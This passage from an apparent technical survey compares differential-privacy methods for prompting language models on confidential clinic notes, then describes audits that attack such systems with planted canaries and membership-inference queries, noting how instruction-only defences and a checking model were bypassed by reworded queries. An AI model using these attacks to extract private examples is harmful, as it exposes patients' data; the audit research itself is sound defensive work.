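| Tweets | 44.5 | 48.2 | 41.7 | 59.6 | 56.6 | 62.4 |
| AriseTV | 76.6 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 82.6 | 75.2 | 83.7 |
| MPQA | 53.1 | 68.9 | 33.3 | 80.2 | 68.9 | 86.0 |

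With the better public dataset, POST came within about six points of training directly on the large model, and within about one point on SST-2 and AriseTV. The last column shows that private soft prompts can learn MPQA, so the set-up, not the task, caused the failure with RoBERTa-large.

Choosing the public data is difficult. Wang and colleagues recommend texts from a similar task, and on AriseTV, news articles worked well while tweets left the model slightly worse than zero-shot. But on MPQA, accuracy was 68.9% with film reviews, which have the same two labels, and 80.2% with a set of yes-or-no questions. Without privacy noise, the film reviews did better. The host has no private notes for testing the candidate datasets, and the clinic would use more of its privacy budget if it tested them. The suggested rule for setting α has the same problem because it requires both models' accuracy on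 the private task, though many values of α worked well.

For SST-2, the better public dataset was IMDb film reviews, which come with sentiment labels. A prompt trained on those labels would need no private data and might do about as well, but the main comparisons don't include it.

POST is much weaker when the answer has several tokens. On the film tasks, which were tested only without privacy noise, it raised accuracy from 70.8% to 75.7% for directors and from 51.3% to 61.4% for genres. Training directly on the large model reached 92.3% and 89.4%, so the transfer achieved only about a quarter of the gain from direct training.

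The method saves computation. With GPT2-XL and SST-2, local training and transfer took 409 minutes, compared with 2,660 minutes for training on the full model without transfer. Distillation took another 1,203 minutes, but the host does this only once for all its customers. In one test, fewer than 100 public texts were enough.

In return, the host must release a small model that imitates its own, run a training job for every customer's prompt, and let customers use vectors in place of text. It also has a commercial reason to keep the small model weak, which conflicts with the clinic's interest because a better small model usually makes the transfer work better. When Wang and colleagues gave the small version of RoBERTa three layers instead of two, it scored 66.7% on tweets by itself, while the transferred prompt scored 61.5% on the large model, so a customer would have had no reason to pay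 for the large model.

A text prompt avoids some of these demands. DP-OPT, which Junyuan Hong and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a local model to write a private text prompt that the clinic can paste into any hosted model. With the small GPT-2 as the local model and Llama-2-7B as the hosted one, DP-OPT scored 72.6% on SST-2, far below POST. It scored 92.2% with the much stronger Vicuna 7B as the local model and GPT-3 Davinci as the hosted one. A clinic that can run a 7-billion-parameter model could also train that model privately with LoRA and use it directly.

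### Adding noise to activations

The multimodal method by Ngong and colleagues, which inserts a noisy average of activations into the model, also stores what private examples taught as numbers. For the tests on VizWiz, the software formed 100 groups of nine examples and ran each group through Qwen-VL, an open model with 32 layers. It limited each layer's activations to a length of C = 1. By the paper's formula, one example can move the average by at most

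√32 · C/100 ≈ 0.057.

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.21 to every number. The software then uses labelled public examples to learn which attention heads to overwrite with the noisy average.

Accuracy stayed surprisingly close to the noise-free result with this much noise. Each layer of Qwen-VL has 4,096 of these numbers, so the noise in a layer has a length of about 13, while the average it hides has a length of at most 1, and the model receives something close to pure noise. Using 1,000 groups instead of 50 cuts the noise by a factor of 20, but accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 50.6% across that range. On a task of telling two kinds of flower apart, the noisy version scored 96.2% and the noise-free version 76.8%.

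These results suggest that much of the gain comes from choosing which heads to overwrite rather than from the private examples. But accuracy on VizWiz rose towards the noise-free result as ε increased to 5, which suggests that the average contributes something. A test that inserted pure noise in the same way would separate the two effects, but Ngong and colleagues compare their method only with zero-shot prompting and the noise-free version.

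A version for organizations with no public examples has a gap in its privacy proof. This version uses private data to learn which heads are useful, keeps the 12 most promising combinations, and picks one of them using noisy scores. The proof covers only the final pick, but changing one private example could also change which 12 combinations are on the list. A combination that could be picked before might then become impossible to pick, and the noise in the scores doesn't hide that. An organization could close the gap by drawing up the list without its private data.

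## What the cloud provider must supply and what it sees

Soft prompts and averaged activations need access to a model's internals, which commercial services rarely give. A noisy vote works with any model that returns answers, but on a commercial service every prompt, with private notes in it, goes to the company that hosts the model. Hanke and colleagues separate three leaks in such a system:

- Private examples can reach the provider while the clinic builds or uses its prompts.
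- Every new query reaches the provider.
- Private examples can reach users through the answers.

Every method in this field limits what users can learn about the private examples, but many don't limit what the provider sees. Suppose the clinic runs Wu and colleagues' ten-prompt vote on a hosted model, with a total ε of 1 for 10,000 queries. Users who see only the winning departments learn very little about the beekeeper. But the software draws each note for about 1 query in 200, so the provider receives the beekeeper's note, word for word, about 50 times, along with all the other notes. PromptPATE sends the provider fewer notes, 200 in its main experiments, but sends each one up to 500 times.

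The guarantee may then protect the notes from the wrong party. If only the clinic's own staff use the system, and they are already allowed to read the old notes, leaks to users hardly matter and the provider is the only outsider.

No method for hosted models protects the query, because the provider's model has to read a new note to sort it. Hanke and colleagues mention computing on encrypted queries as a possible solution, but in 2024 they considered it far from ready for models of this size. For now, a clinic has to rely on a contract. OpenAI, for example, offers organizations a zero data retention program, which is a promise about storage that the clinic has to trust the company to keep.

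### What each method needs

The table shows what a model must supply at each stage. The last column shows whether the guarantee also limits what the company hosting the model can learn about the private examples.

| Method | To process private examples | To answer queries | Covers the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy vote on labels | Text output | Text output | No |
| Embedding or keyword aggregation | Text output | Text output | No |
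| PromptPATE | Text output | Text output | No |
| Product of experts | Log-probability of each label | The same | No |
| Mixing with zero-shot predictions | Logits for every token | The same | No |
| Synthetic demonstrations | Token probabilities or logits | Text output | If a local model writes them |
| Private evolution | Text output and an embedding model | Text output | If the embedding model is local |
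| Soft prompts | Gradients | Acceptance of vectors | If the clinic trains them locally |
| POST | Gradients of a small local copy | A host that trains and installs vectors | Yes |
| DP-OPT | Text output from a local model | Text output | Yes |

OpenAI's main programming interface currently rules out several of these. Its reference page, *Create a model response*, lists text, images, audio and files as inputs, so a customer can't submit trained vectors. The optional outputs include log-probabilities but not gradients, activations or full logits.

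Even log-probabilities are hard to get from the newer models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reports that most GPT-5 models reject requests for them with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 returns them with reasoning switched off, but not when the answer has to follow a fixed JSON format. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max" and none that turns reasoning off, so that model probably returns no log-probabilities either. A clinic could still use it for label votes, keyword and embedding aggregation, PromptPATE and private evolution, or give it a finished text prompt made elsewhere.

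Services that do return log-probabilities may return too few. GPT-4 Turbo gave them for only the 20 most likely tokens, compared with 100 for GPT-3. The noisy vote reached 16% accuracy on TREC, which is no better than guessing among six labels. Hanke and colleagues attribute this to the 20-token limit, since the right label was often missing from those tokens. The vote doesn't need probabilities, so reading the model's answer as text should avoid the problem.

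The product of experts also works if the provider returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. Any other token has a probability below 5%, and with γ = 2 the method raises every probability below 13.5% to the same floor, so the missing values aren't needed. Tang and colleagues' method would lose information under this limit because it needs probabilities for 100 chosen tokens from every prompt.

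### Sending only protected text

A clinic can keep its notes from the provider by processing them only on a model it runs itself and sending the provider just the result. Synthetic demonstrations suit this arrangement because the privacy guarantee on the finished text then holds against the provider as well as users. The local model can be much weaker than the hosted one. For example, Gao and colleagues used demonstrations written by Llama-2-7B to prompt GPT-4o mini.

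Private evolution needs even less equipment. The hosted model writes and paraphrases the candidates, while the clinic runs only a small embedding model to match its notes to them and count the votes. The provider learns which candidates survive each round, but the noise in the vote counts limits what this reveals about the notes.

### DP-OPT: a private instruction

A prompt can also teach a task through its instruction. *DP-OPT* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds on DLN-1, an earlier method in which a language model tries an instruction on training examples, reviews its mistakes and writes a better instruction. Without protection, this can leak private text. One DLN-1 prompt for film reviews contained three training examples word for word except for capitalization.

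DP-OPT has the model write the instruction by private votes. A clinic would take these steps, all but the last on its own computers:

1. Classify the training notes with a plain instruction, and record which answers are right and wrong.
2. Draw a random batch of these notes and split it into disjoint subsets.
3. For each subset, show the local model the current instruction with that subset's successes and errors, ask for an improved instruction, and take the next token it writes.
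4. Count the votes for each token and release the winner of a noisy comparison. If no token is far enough ahead, try a new batch, and end the instruction after two failures in a row.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to 50 tokens, and write several candidate instructions this way.
6. Test the candidates on a separate set of private notes, and choose one with the exponential mechanism, using the number of correct answers as the score.
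7. Send the chosen instruction to the hosted model with every query.

The comparison in step 4 uses a mechanism called LimitedDomain, which considers only the ten most popular tokens and the option of releasing nothing. That option's score is the vote count of the eleventh most popular token plus a margin of

1 + 2 ln(2/δ₀)/ε₀,

where ε₀ and δ₀ are the privacy parameters for one token, before amplification by subsampling. (The 2 inside the logarithm reflects that one changed vote affects two counts.) For film reviews, with ε₀ = 1.8 and δ₀ = 5×10⁻⁷, the margin is about 18 votes out of 205. For TREC it is about 34 out of 102. The name of the beekeeper's experimental drug, with one vote at most, has practically no chance.

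Hong and colleagues used Vicuna 7B as the local model and DaVinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, as the hosted one. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The Disaster dataset contains sentences to be classified as relevant or irrelevant to a disaster.

| Task | Zero-shot | DP-OPT, ε = 8 | DP-OPT without noise | Five real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 94.7 |
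| TREC | 51.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 79.1 |
| MPQA | 84.5 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 88.8 |
| Disaster | 76.4 | 78.9 | 79.0 | 69.0 |

Privacy noise lowered accuracy by less than a point on average. The average gain over zero-shot was 5 points, but most of it came from TREC, where accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The average gain on the other three tasks was 1.2 points.

It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from private data. One film-review prompt at ε = 8 contains the examples "a movie that is a masterpiece" and "the movie was a disaster", which any language model could invent. A training text reads "the movie is a disaster", but this wording is common enough that many subsets could have voted for it. The sample prompt at ε = 2 contains only the original instruction. Hong and colleagues don't test an instruction that the model improved without seeing private examples,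 so their experiments can't separate the effect of the private data from that of the model's own rewriting.

A prompt that works on one hosted model may fail on another. On the Disaster dataset, DP-OPT's prompts scored 78.9% with DaVinci-003 but 42.9% with Llama-2-70b, which is worse than random guessing. Llama scored 69.6% when given five real examples. A clinic can test candidate prompts on its private notes with a local model, but running the same test on the hosted model would send those notes to the provider. To catch such a failure in advance without exposing private notes, the clinic would need public notes with known labels.

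### Randomising data before it leaves

Another approach is to alter each record before sending it. Under local differential privacy, a randomised procedure Q is applied to one person's value at a time, and for any two values a and a′ and any set O of possible outputs,

Q(O | a) ≤ e^ε · Q(O | a′).

Nobody who receives the output can tell with much confidence which value went in, so patients could randomise their own data and wouldn't have to trust the clinic.

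Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Differentially Private In-Context Learning*, do this to the labels of demonstrations with randomised response, a technique from 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. With M possible labels, a true label y becomes y′ with probability

e^ε / (M − 1 + e^ε) if y′ = y, and 1 / (M − 1 + e^ε) for each other label.

Suppose the clinic has four departments and uses ε = 1. The label on the beekeeper's note stays "allergy" with probability 47.5% and changes to each of the other three departments with probability 17.5%. The clinic should randomise each label once and reuse the result. The algorithm in Zheng and colleagues' paper draws new noise for every query, so a provider that saw the same note many times would soon recognise the true label as the most frequent one.

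The tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo with 32 demonstrations and two labels per task. With two labels, a label stays true 73% of the time at ε = 1. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six runs.

| Task | Zero-shot | ε = 0 (random labels) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 85.6 | 91.0 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Subjective or objective | 57.3 | 58.6 | 65.3 | 74.1 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
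| Hate speech | 83.0 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| Spam | 78.3 | 70.2 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 94.4 | 95.9 |

At ε = 1, randomising the labels lowered scores by 2 to 11 points. The ε values don't cover the selection of demonstrations, which Zheng and colleagues chose by how well they worked with their true labels before randomising the labels. On hate speech, most of the gain over zero-shot came from the example texts, since demonstrations with completely random labels scored 91.3%.

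Those texts go to the provider unchanged, which is a much bigger problem for a clinic. Zheng and colleagues treat the inputs as not sensitive, but a case note contains nearly everything a patient would want to hide. The text often reveals the label too. A provider that wants to know whether a film review is positive can ignore the noisy label, which is right 73% of the time at ε = 1, and classify the review with its own model. The method makes sense only when the text is harmless to reveal and doesn't predict the label, for instance if the input is a voter's public profile and the label is the vote.

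Randomising the words of the text is also possible, but it can greatly reduce performance. Hong and colleagues ran DLN-1 on training texts whose words they had randomly replaced, favouring similar words. At a nominal ε of 8, the resulting prompts scored 31% on TREC with Vicuna 7B, compared with 65% for DP-OPT. The comparison is rough because the word-level ε measures a different guarantee, in which protection weakens as two words get further apart in meaning.

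### Tables of patient data

Short structured records are easier to randomise in full. *DP-TabICL* (Carey, Bhaila and colleagues, 2024) studies records such as a blood donor's history, which a template turns into sentences for the prompt. Its local method applies randomised response to every entry, including the label, and divides ε among the entries.

With four yes-or-no entries and a label, ε = 1 leaves only 0.2 for each, so an entry stays true 55% of the time. A single randomised row is almost worthless as a demonstration. The method therefore first estimates what the whole table looked like before the noise. For one yes-or-no entry that stays true with probability p, if λ is the share of "yes" in the noisy data, the estimated true share is

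π ≈ (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

If 30% of donors really answered yes, about 48% of the noisy answers will be yes, and the formula turns 48% back into 30%. It also multiplies any error in the noisy share by ten. With 1,000 donors, that share typically varies by 1.6 points, so the estimate varies by about 16 points. Carey and colleagues estimate the shares of all combinations of entries at once in the same way, then draw rows from the estimated table and write the demonstrations from them. The number of combinations limits the method to about 14 yes-or-no entries.

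Their other method is for an organization that holds the true table. It draws a random sample, splits it into groups, and computes noisy averages for each group, or the most common value where an average makes no sense. Each group's results become one demonstration that describes a typical member. The results table shows accuracy in percent with Llama-2-13B and four demonstrations. "Most common label" is the score for always giving the same answer.

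| Task | Most common label | Randomised rows, ε = 1 | Rows without noise | Group averages, ε = 1 | Averages without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 77 | 73 | 61 | 80 |
| House prices | 50 | 58 | 58 | 61 | 63 |
| Diabetes | 60 | 64 | 65 | 68 | 73 |
| Heart disease | 55 | 62 | 60 | 76 | 75 |

For randomised rows, accuracy showed no trend from ε = 1 to ε = 50. Carey and colleagues think this is because the reconstruction cancels out the noise. A simpler explanation is that the rows taught the model very little. On heart disease, four rows without noise gave 60% accuracy, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 85% when trained on the whole table without privacy.

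Group averages did much better on heart disease, but private naive Bayes, another simple statistical method, nearly matched them at ε = 1 with 74%. At ε = 25, naive Bayes scored 84%, while the group averages stayed at 76%. A clinic with a table this size may not need a language model.

Local differential privacy is also stricter than a clinic needs if it is worried only about the provider. The clinic already holds the true records, so it can compute a noisy vote or average itself and send only the result. Hiding one record's effect on a result computed from many records takes far less noise than hiding the record itself.

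### Why use a hosted model at all?

Synthetic demonstrations and DP-OPT keep the old notes inside the clinic only if the clinic can run a reasonably capable model. Hanke and colleagues argue that a clinic with such a model should adapt it with private training and use it to answer the queries too. The provider would then see neither the old notes nor the new ones, and the noise added in training would protect the old notes from users. This need not reduce accuracy, since privately fine-tuning Vicuna 7B with LoRA scored about nine points higher on average than using it to write DP-OPT prompts for DaVinci-003.

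Hong and colleagues argue for the hosted model because the strongest models are proprietary and keeping a large model running for users is expensive. A small local model can write a prompt once for a much larger one, and DP-OPT needs far less memory than training because it never computes gradients. Also, the nine-point gap was measured on four short classification tasks, the kind of work where a small fine-tuned model does best. It is weak evidence about tasks such as drafting a treatment plan from a long record, where a small model may be inadequate however well the clinic trains it.

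Sending the provider the queries is harder to justify. A clinic that won't trust a provider with 8,000 old notes has no good reason to send it the next 10,000, which are just as confidential. If the clinic does trust the provider with the new notes, perhaps under a contract, the same contract could cover the old ones, and an ordinary noisy vote on the hosted model would be enough to protect patients' privacy from users. Withholding only the examples from the provider makes sense when the queries are much less sensitive than the examples, as when a public service uses confidential case notes to answer general questions about allergies.

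## Attacks and audits that test the guarantees

A proof of differential privacy applies to an algorithm as written, and the software that a clinic runs may differ from it. An audit attacks the running system and turns the attack's success into a lower bound on the true ε. It relies on a limit that every (ε, δ)-private system must obey:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly accuses. Solving for ε gives

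ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If an attack correctly identifies 60% of members and wrongly labels 30% of non-members as members, ε is at least ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.69, ignoring δ. A claim that the system satisfies ε = 0.5 would therefore be false.

Because of sampling error, with 100 trials of each kind the true rates could plausibly be 50% and 40%, so the audit would show only that ε is at least about 0.2. With 10,000 trials of each kind, this lower bound would rise to about 0.65. High values of ε are especially hard to prove this way, because showing that ε is at least 8 requires an attack that makes fewer than one false accusation in 2,981 trials.

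An audit can show that a stated ε is too low, but not that it is correct, because a better attack might succeed where the audit's attack failed.

### Attacks on ordinary records

Many tests of protected systems are average-case attacks, which try to detect ordinary records drawn from a dataset. They indicate the risk to a typical patient from a typical attacker. Differential privacy provides a stronger guarantee, because it also limits how well the best possible attack can detect the most easily detected record.

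Romijnders and colleagues tested their product of experts with an attack that treats an unusually high likelihood as a sign of membership. The table gives the attack's AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Protection | AGNews | DBPedia | TREC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.569 | 0.636 | 0.939 |
| ε = 1 | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.538 | 0.535 |

The test gave the attacker likelihoods, although a user of the protected system sees only the chosen label. Even so, the attack's AUC was far below the maximum the guarantee permits, which for δ = 0 is e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 0.73 at ε = 1. The drop on GSM8K is impressive, but on the other datasets the attack was weak even without protection. A stronger attack might have revealed a larger difference, since Duan and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.84 on DBPedia against prompts with one demonstration.

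Tang and colleagues found significant leakage from ordinary prompts, while attacks on their private synthetic demonstrations did no better than guessing. The noise may be only part of the reason, because each synthetic token comes from an average over many prompts with newly drawn examples, which would make a typical record hard to detect even without noise.

Tests by Joo and colleagues gave similar results. Their attacker enters the first few words of a candidate text and checks whether the model's completion resembles the rest. Against their clustering method, the attack's AUC was around or below 0.6 at ε = 1, 3 and 8, but it was also only 0.592 in one test of the same kind of aggregation without privacy noise. With 40 members and either 40 or 160 non-members, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is 0.05 to 0.065, so the test couldn't distinguish between these settings. The attack was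 also poorly suited to the method, because it looks for private text in the output, while the method chooses among answers written from public examples.

### Planting a record

A worst-case audit gives the attacker every advantage the definition allows. The auditor plants a record, called a canary, in some runs but not others, then sends a query meant to reveal whether it is there. For the clinic, the query might be, "If the beekeeper's note appears above, answer cardiology; otherwise answer neurology." Only the prompt that contains the note should produce a vote for cardiology, and the auditor tries to detect that one vote despite the noise.

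ContextLeak, the audit by Choi and colleagues, plants the canary with probability one half. For the canary, they tried 64 random hexadecimal characters, strings of rare words, and false statements such as "The sun rises in the west." The random characters generally worked best. An automatic prompt optimizer improved the wording of the query only slightly.

The audit covered the noisy vote and embedding aggregation from Wu and colleagues, using Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1 on four datasets. Each private answer combined the outputs of ten prompts, each with two examples. The auditor looked at the noisy counts for the vote and, for embeddings, measured how far the noisy average had moved in the direction the canary should push it.

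Measured ε rose with stated ε in every combination of model and dataset:

| Stated ε | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ε | 0.54–0.87 | 0.91–1.23 | 1.41–1.72 | 1.95–2.16 | 2.18–2.81 |

At a stated ε of 8, the attacker detected roughly 70% to 87% of the canaries and raised a false alarm in 10% of the runs without a canary. This is a serious leak, even though the measured ε of about 2 is well below the stated 8.

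The measured values level off mainly because of how the audit calculates them. Choi and colleagues fixed the false positive rate at 10%, which caps one of their two formulas at ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. The other formula, based on missed canaries, exceeds 2.3 only when the attack misses fewer than one canary in eleven. They suggest instead that splitting examples among several prompts provides privacy of its own, and that the theoretical analysis may be too pessimistic at high ε. But a later audit of the same noisy vote measured an ε of 7.9 at a stated 8, so that explanation doesn't hold for the vote.

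The low values are uncertain too. By default, the audits used 100 queries, about 50 of them without the canary, so a 10% false positive rate means about five false alarms. The calculation also leaves out δ and doesn't account for sampling error. The steady rise across all twelve combinations is much stronger evidence than any single value.

Choi and colleagues also tested defences that consist only of instructions. One told the model never to disclose its examples, and a stronger one also told it not to reveal anything about them. In the strongest defence, GPT-5 checked each answer for leaks, which stopped a crude attack that asked the model to print all its examples. Under every defence, however, the ContextLeak query revealed whether the canary was present, because the answer was a single ordinary label. Xia and colleagues likewise found that a checking model blocked some direct questions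 about text generation systems, but a reworded question about similar text still detected members with an AUC of at least 0.99 without noise.

In Choi and colleagues' tests, the noisy vote reached most of its achievable accuracy by a measured ε of about 0.4. The remaining gap to ordinary prompting persisted without noise, so it came from splitting up the examples. Their conclusion that existing methods either leak badly or greatly reduce answer quality is therefore too harsh for the noisy vote, but it fits embedding aggregation, where a larger privacy budget barely improved the answers.

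An audit can miss a leak. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, ContextLeak detected the canary with only 50% to 53% accuracy, even without noise. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak ability to follow instructions. But Xia and colleagues detected members almost perfectly with the same model before adding noise. They told it to act as a text verification system and answer yes or no, so ContextLeak's failure probably had more to do with its question than with the model's limits.

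### Simulating the noise

SnapAudit, the method by Xia and colleagues, makes large audits affordable by separating the model's answers from the privacy noise. Its steps are:

1. Run the model many times with and without the target record, and save the results before any noise is added.
2. Draw from these saved results and apply the privacy mechanism's randomness to them hundreds of thousands of times.
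3. Count how often the attack succeeds, and lower the result to allow for sampling error.

Only the first step uses the language model. At temperature 0, a model's answers are nearly the same each time, so the saved results hardly vary. In one example with three prompts, the count was always one yes and two noes with the record, and three noes without it. The auditor can then reuse the saved results to test any number of noise levels. Testing five values of ε for the noisy vote this way took 3,224 seconds, compared with 17,721 seconds when the researchers repeated the whole attack for each value.

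The next table shows the ε measured on Llama-3.1-8B when the attacker sees only the protected output. The tests use AGNews for the label methods and SAMSum for the text methods.

| Method | Stated ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy vote | 0.94 | 3.93 | 7.88 | 15.06 |
| Product of experts | 0.76 | 3.63 | 6.72 | 7.65 |
| Keywords, joint exponential | 0.79 | 3.67 | 6.62 | 7.67 |
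| Embedding aggregation | 0.67 | 2.81 | 5.61 | 10.97 |

For the noisy vote, the attack produced an estimate of ε almost as high as the stated value. Counting successes alone couldn't establish such high values, so the estimate also uses the known shape of Gaussian noise. With that information, the earlier rates of 60% and 30% imply an ε of about 3.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, rather than 0.69. This approach doesn't work for the exponential mechanisms, whose estimates can't exceed about 8.6 with 50,000 saved results. Their low estimates at ε = 16 are therefore weak evidence of how private those methods are.

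The gap for embeddings has a different cause. The guarantee allows for one embedding moving by 2, the maximum distance, but the embeddings of "Yes" and "No" are only 0.7 apart. The most distant pair Xia and colleagues found, two strings of unrelated words, was 1.53 apart. They also made the model choose its zero-shot candidates from those two strings. A real user normally couldn't control the candidates, so would learn less.

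These results weaken the argument for accepting a large ε, which assumes that real attackers are far weaker than the worst case. The target records in SnapAudit were ordinary examples drawn at random, and the attacks on labels needed only a direct question. Someone who has a copy of a patient's note and can send free text to the clinic's system may already be close to the worst case. However, both audits test single answers, so they provide no evidence about the total privacy loss over thousands of queries, which also depends on subsampling and composition.

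### Errors between the proof and the software

Xia and colleagues also found errors with SnapAudit. When they used Wu and colleagues' noise formula with a stated ε of 16, they measured an ε of 17.3, which proves that the formula adds too little noise at that setting. They also tested embedding aggregation with a single prompt, where the true sensitivity is 2 but the original proof uses 1. At a stated ε of 4, they measured 6.35.

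Another test deliberately included a common programming mistake, passing the noise's variance to a function that expects its standard deviation. At ε = 8, this reduced the standard deviation from 0.85 to 0.85², or 0.72, and the audit measured an ε of 9.62. At small ε, the standard deviation is above 1, so squaring it adds noise, and a developer who tested only those settings would miss the mistake.

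An audit of a program's output can show that something is wrong without showing where. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) examine the program's internal steps instead. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every noise function, then replays those outputs while running the program on a neighbouring dataset. If steps that should depend only on the noisy results still differ between the two runs, private data has reached them by another route. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise function differ by more than the declared sensitivity.

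Suppose the clinic's software builds its list of departments from the private notes. If the only rheumatology note is removed, the list gets shorter, and the replay exposes the difference. Adding more noise to the votes wouldn't fix this leak.

Cebere and colleagues found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. The libraries they tested include Opacus, which is used for DPSGD, and IBM's Diffprivlib. The violations range from wrong sensitivities in data preparation to decisions that depended on private data. Using an established library is still safer than writing the noise code from scratch, but testing is still necessary.

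The software also often departs from the proof in how it samples. With Poisson sampling, a clinic that expects 40 notes per query gets about 28 to 52 in most draws, so drawing exactly 40 is simpler. Joo and colleagues draw fixed-size samples, as do Tang and colleagues. Joo's team uses a theorem for such samples in one part of its accounting, but for the Gaussian noise it uses software designed for DPSGD, which normally assumes Poisson sampling. This kind of mismatch can make the true ε much larger than the stated one.

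### One patient, several notes

For a patient with five notes, a guarantee of ε = 1 per note weakens to ε = 5, and δ grows even faster. If δ is 10⁻⁵ per note, the general bound on δ for all five notes is about 0.00086, or about seven times 1/n for a clinic with n = 8,000 notes.

The clinic can avoid this by keeping only one note per patient, or by sampling patients instead of notes and putting all of a patient's notes in the same prompt. Either way, one patient can change only one vote. Neither method covers information about the beekeeper in a relative's note.

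The same problem can go unnoticed when a person's records have different labels. Romijnders and colleagues point out that Tang and colleagues' guarantee treats labels as public and applies to one record within each label. If a patient has one note labelled allergy and another labelled cardiology, the synthetic demonstrations for both labels depend on that patient. The patient's total privacy loss can then be twice the stated ε.

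### Settings chosen on private data

Even the choice of settings can leak private information. Suppose the clinic compares two prompt formats on its private notes and deploys the more accurate one. If one format gets 71 answers right and the other gets 70, a single patient's note may have decided the choice, and anyone who learns which format was chosen gets a small clue about that note.

Research papers usually leave the privacy loss from tuning out of ε. Releasing the results of all 18 settings that Tang and colleagues tried at ε = 4 would bring the total to as much as ε = 72 under basic composition. Releasing only the best result reveals less, but the search still adds to the privacy loss. Romijnders and colleagues chose their clipping limit by comparing accuracy at different values. A clinic that can't tune on public text could set aside part of its privacy budget to choose settings with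 differential privacy, as DP-OPT does when it picks an instruction.

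## Accuracy, privacy budget and money compared

Suppose the clinic runs the ten-prompt vote on its 8,000 notes. Each note has a 1 in 200 chance of being in the draw for a given query, and the software adds noise of 2.8 votes to each count. With δ at 10⁻⁵ or lower, a standard approximation lets the clinic report any of these values of ε for the same software:

- 2.0 for one answer, if the attacker knows which notes the software drew
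- 0.03 for one answer, if the draw is secret
- 1 for 10,000 answers
- 4 for 120,000 answers, which is a year's use at 10,000 a month

Reported values of ε, such as 0.03 and 4, can be compared directly only if they cover the same thing, so the next table lists what ε covers in the main tests of each method. In the table, n is the number of private examples. The last column shows whether the calculation of ε uses the private data. If it does, the value holds only for that dataset.

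| Method | ε covers | δ | Private examples | Labels protected? | ε depends on the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy vote on labels | 10,000 answers | 10⁻⁵ | 5,452 to 8,000 | Yes | No |
| Keyword or embedding aggregation, document questions | 100 answers | 4×10⁻⁶ | 221,329 | Yes | No |
| Product of experts | One answer | 0 | 4 to 25 | Yes | No |
| PromptPATE | Unlimited answers | 10⁻⁶ | 200 or 400 | Yes | Yes |
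| Synthetic demonstrations | Unlimited answers | 1/n | 835 to 40,000 per label | No | No |
| DP-OPT | Unlimited answers | 1/n | 4,430 to 66,674 | Yes | No |
| Soft prompts, prefixes and LoRA | Unlimited answers | 1/n | 1,561 to 85,000 | Yes | No |

The differences in δ are large. For the Disaster dataset, which has 4,430 training sentences, 1/n is about 23 times the δ that Wu and colleagues use for their vote. The definition of neighbouring datasets also varies. Hanke and colleagues add or remove one example, while Romijnders and colleagues replace one, which is stricter.

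Reaching a given ε takes more noise when there are fewer private examples. For ε = 1, Tang and colleagues needed a noise setting of σ = 0.51 on AGNews, which has 30,000 articles per label. They needed σ = 1.36 on TREC, where the smallest label has 835 questions, even though the texts had at most 15 tokens instead of 100.

A privacy guarantee for one answer doesn't automatically cover many answers. Suppose the clinic used the product of experts with eight notes and wanted a total of ε = 4 for 10,000 answers. Each answer could use an ε of only about 0.015. Even if all eight notes indicated the right department with complete certainty, the method would choose it about 26% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four departments.

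### Four methods on one small model

Romijnders and colleagues compared four private methods on Qwen3-4B at a stated ε of 4. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Subsampling" repeatedly draws random subsets of the examples and averages noisy predictions from them.

| Method | AGNews | DBPedia | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 65.4 | 71.2 | 68.4 |
| Synthetic demonstrations | 79.8 | 81.9 | 76.3 |
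| Subsampling, 8 examples | 80.7 | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Hard vote, 8 examples | 65.5 | 46.3 | 52.4 |
| Product of experts, 8 examples | 86.3 | 87.3 | 78.9 |
| Subsampling, 25 examples | 81.5 | 75.2 | 68.1 |
| Hard vote, 25 examples | 85.3 | 85.7 | 76.7 |
| Product of experts, 25 examples | 87.0 | 88.0 | 78.8 |
| 8 real examples, no privacy | 87.5 | 89.9 | 80.5 |
| 25 real examples, no privacy | 87.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

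With eight examples, the hard vote was no better than zero-shot on AGNews and much worse on the other two datasets. With 25 examples, the hard vote came within about two points of the product of experts. The 30-point improvement over hard votes that the paper highlights is from tests with only four examples.

The hard vote's 46% accuracy on DBPedia is lower than the stated noise would explain. By the standard formula, ε = 4 requires noise of about 1.7 votes. With that much noise, eight votes for the same label would still win more than 99% of the time, even with 14 labels. Either the prompts, which had one example each, often disagreed, or the test used more noise than the formula requires.

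The product of experts lost little accuracy to privacy because ε = 4 is a generous budget for one answer. At that budget, with the paper's clipping limit of 2, the method samples from the clipped product of the predictions without flattening it further.

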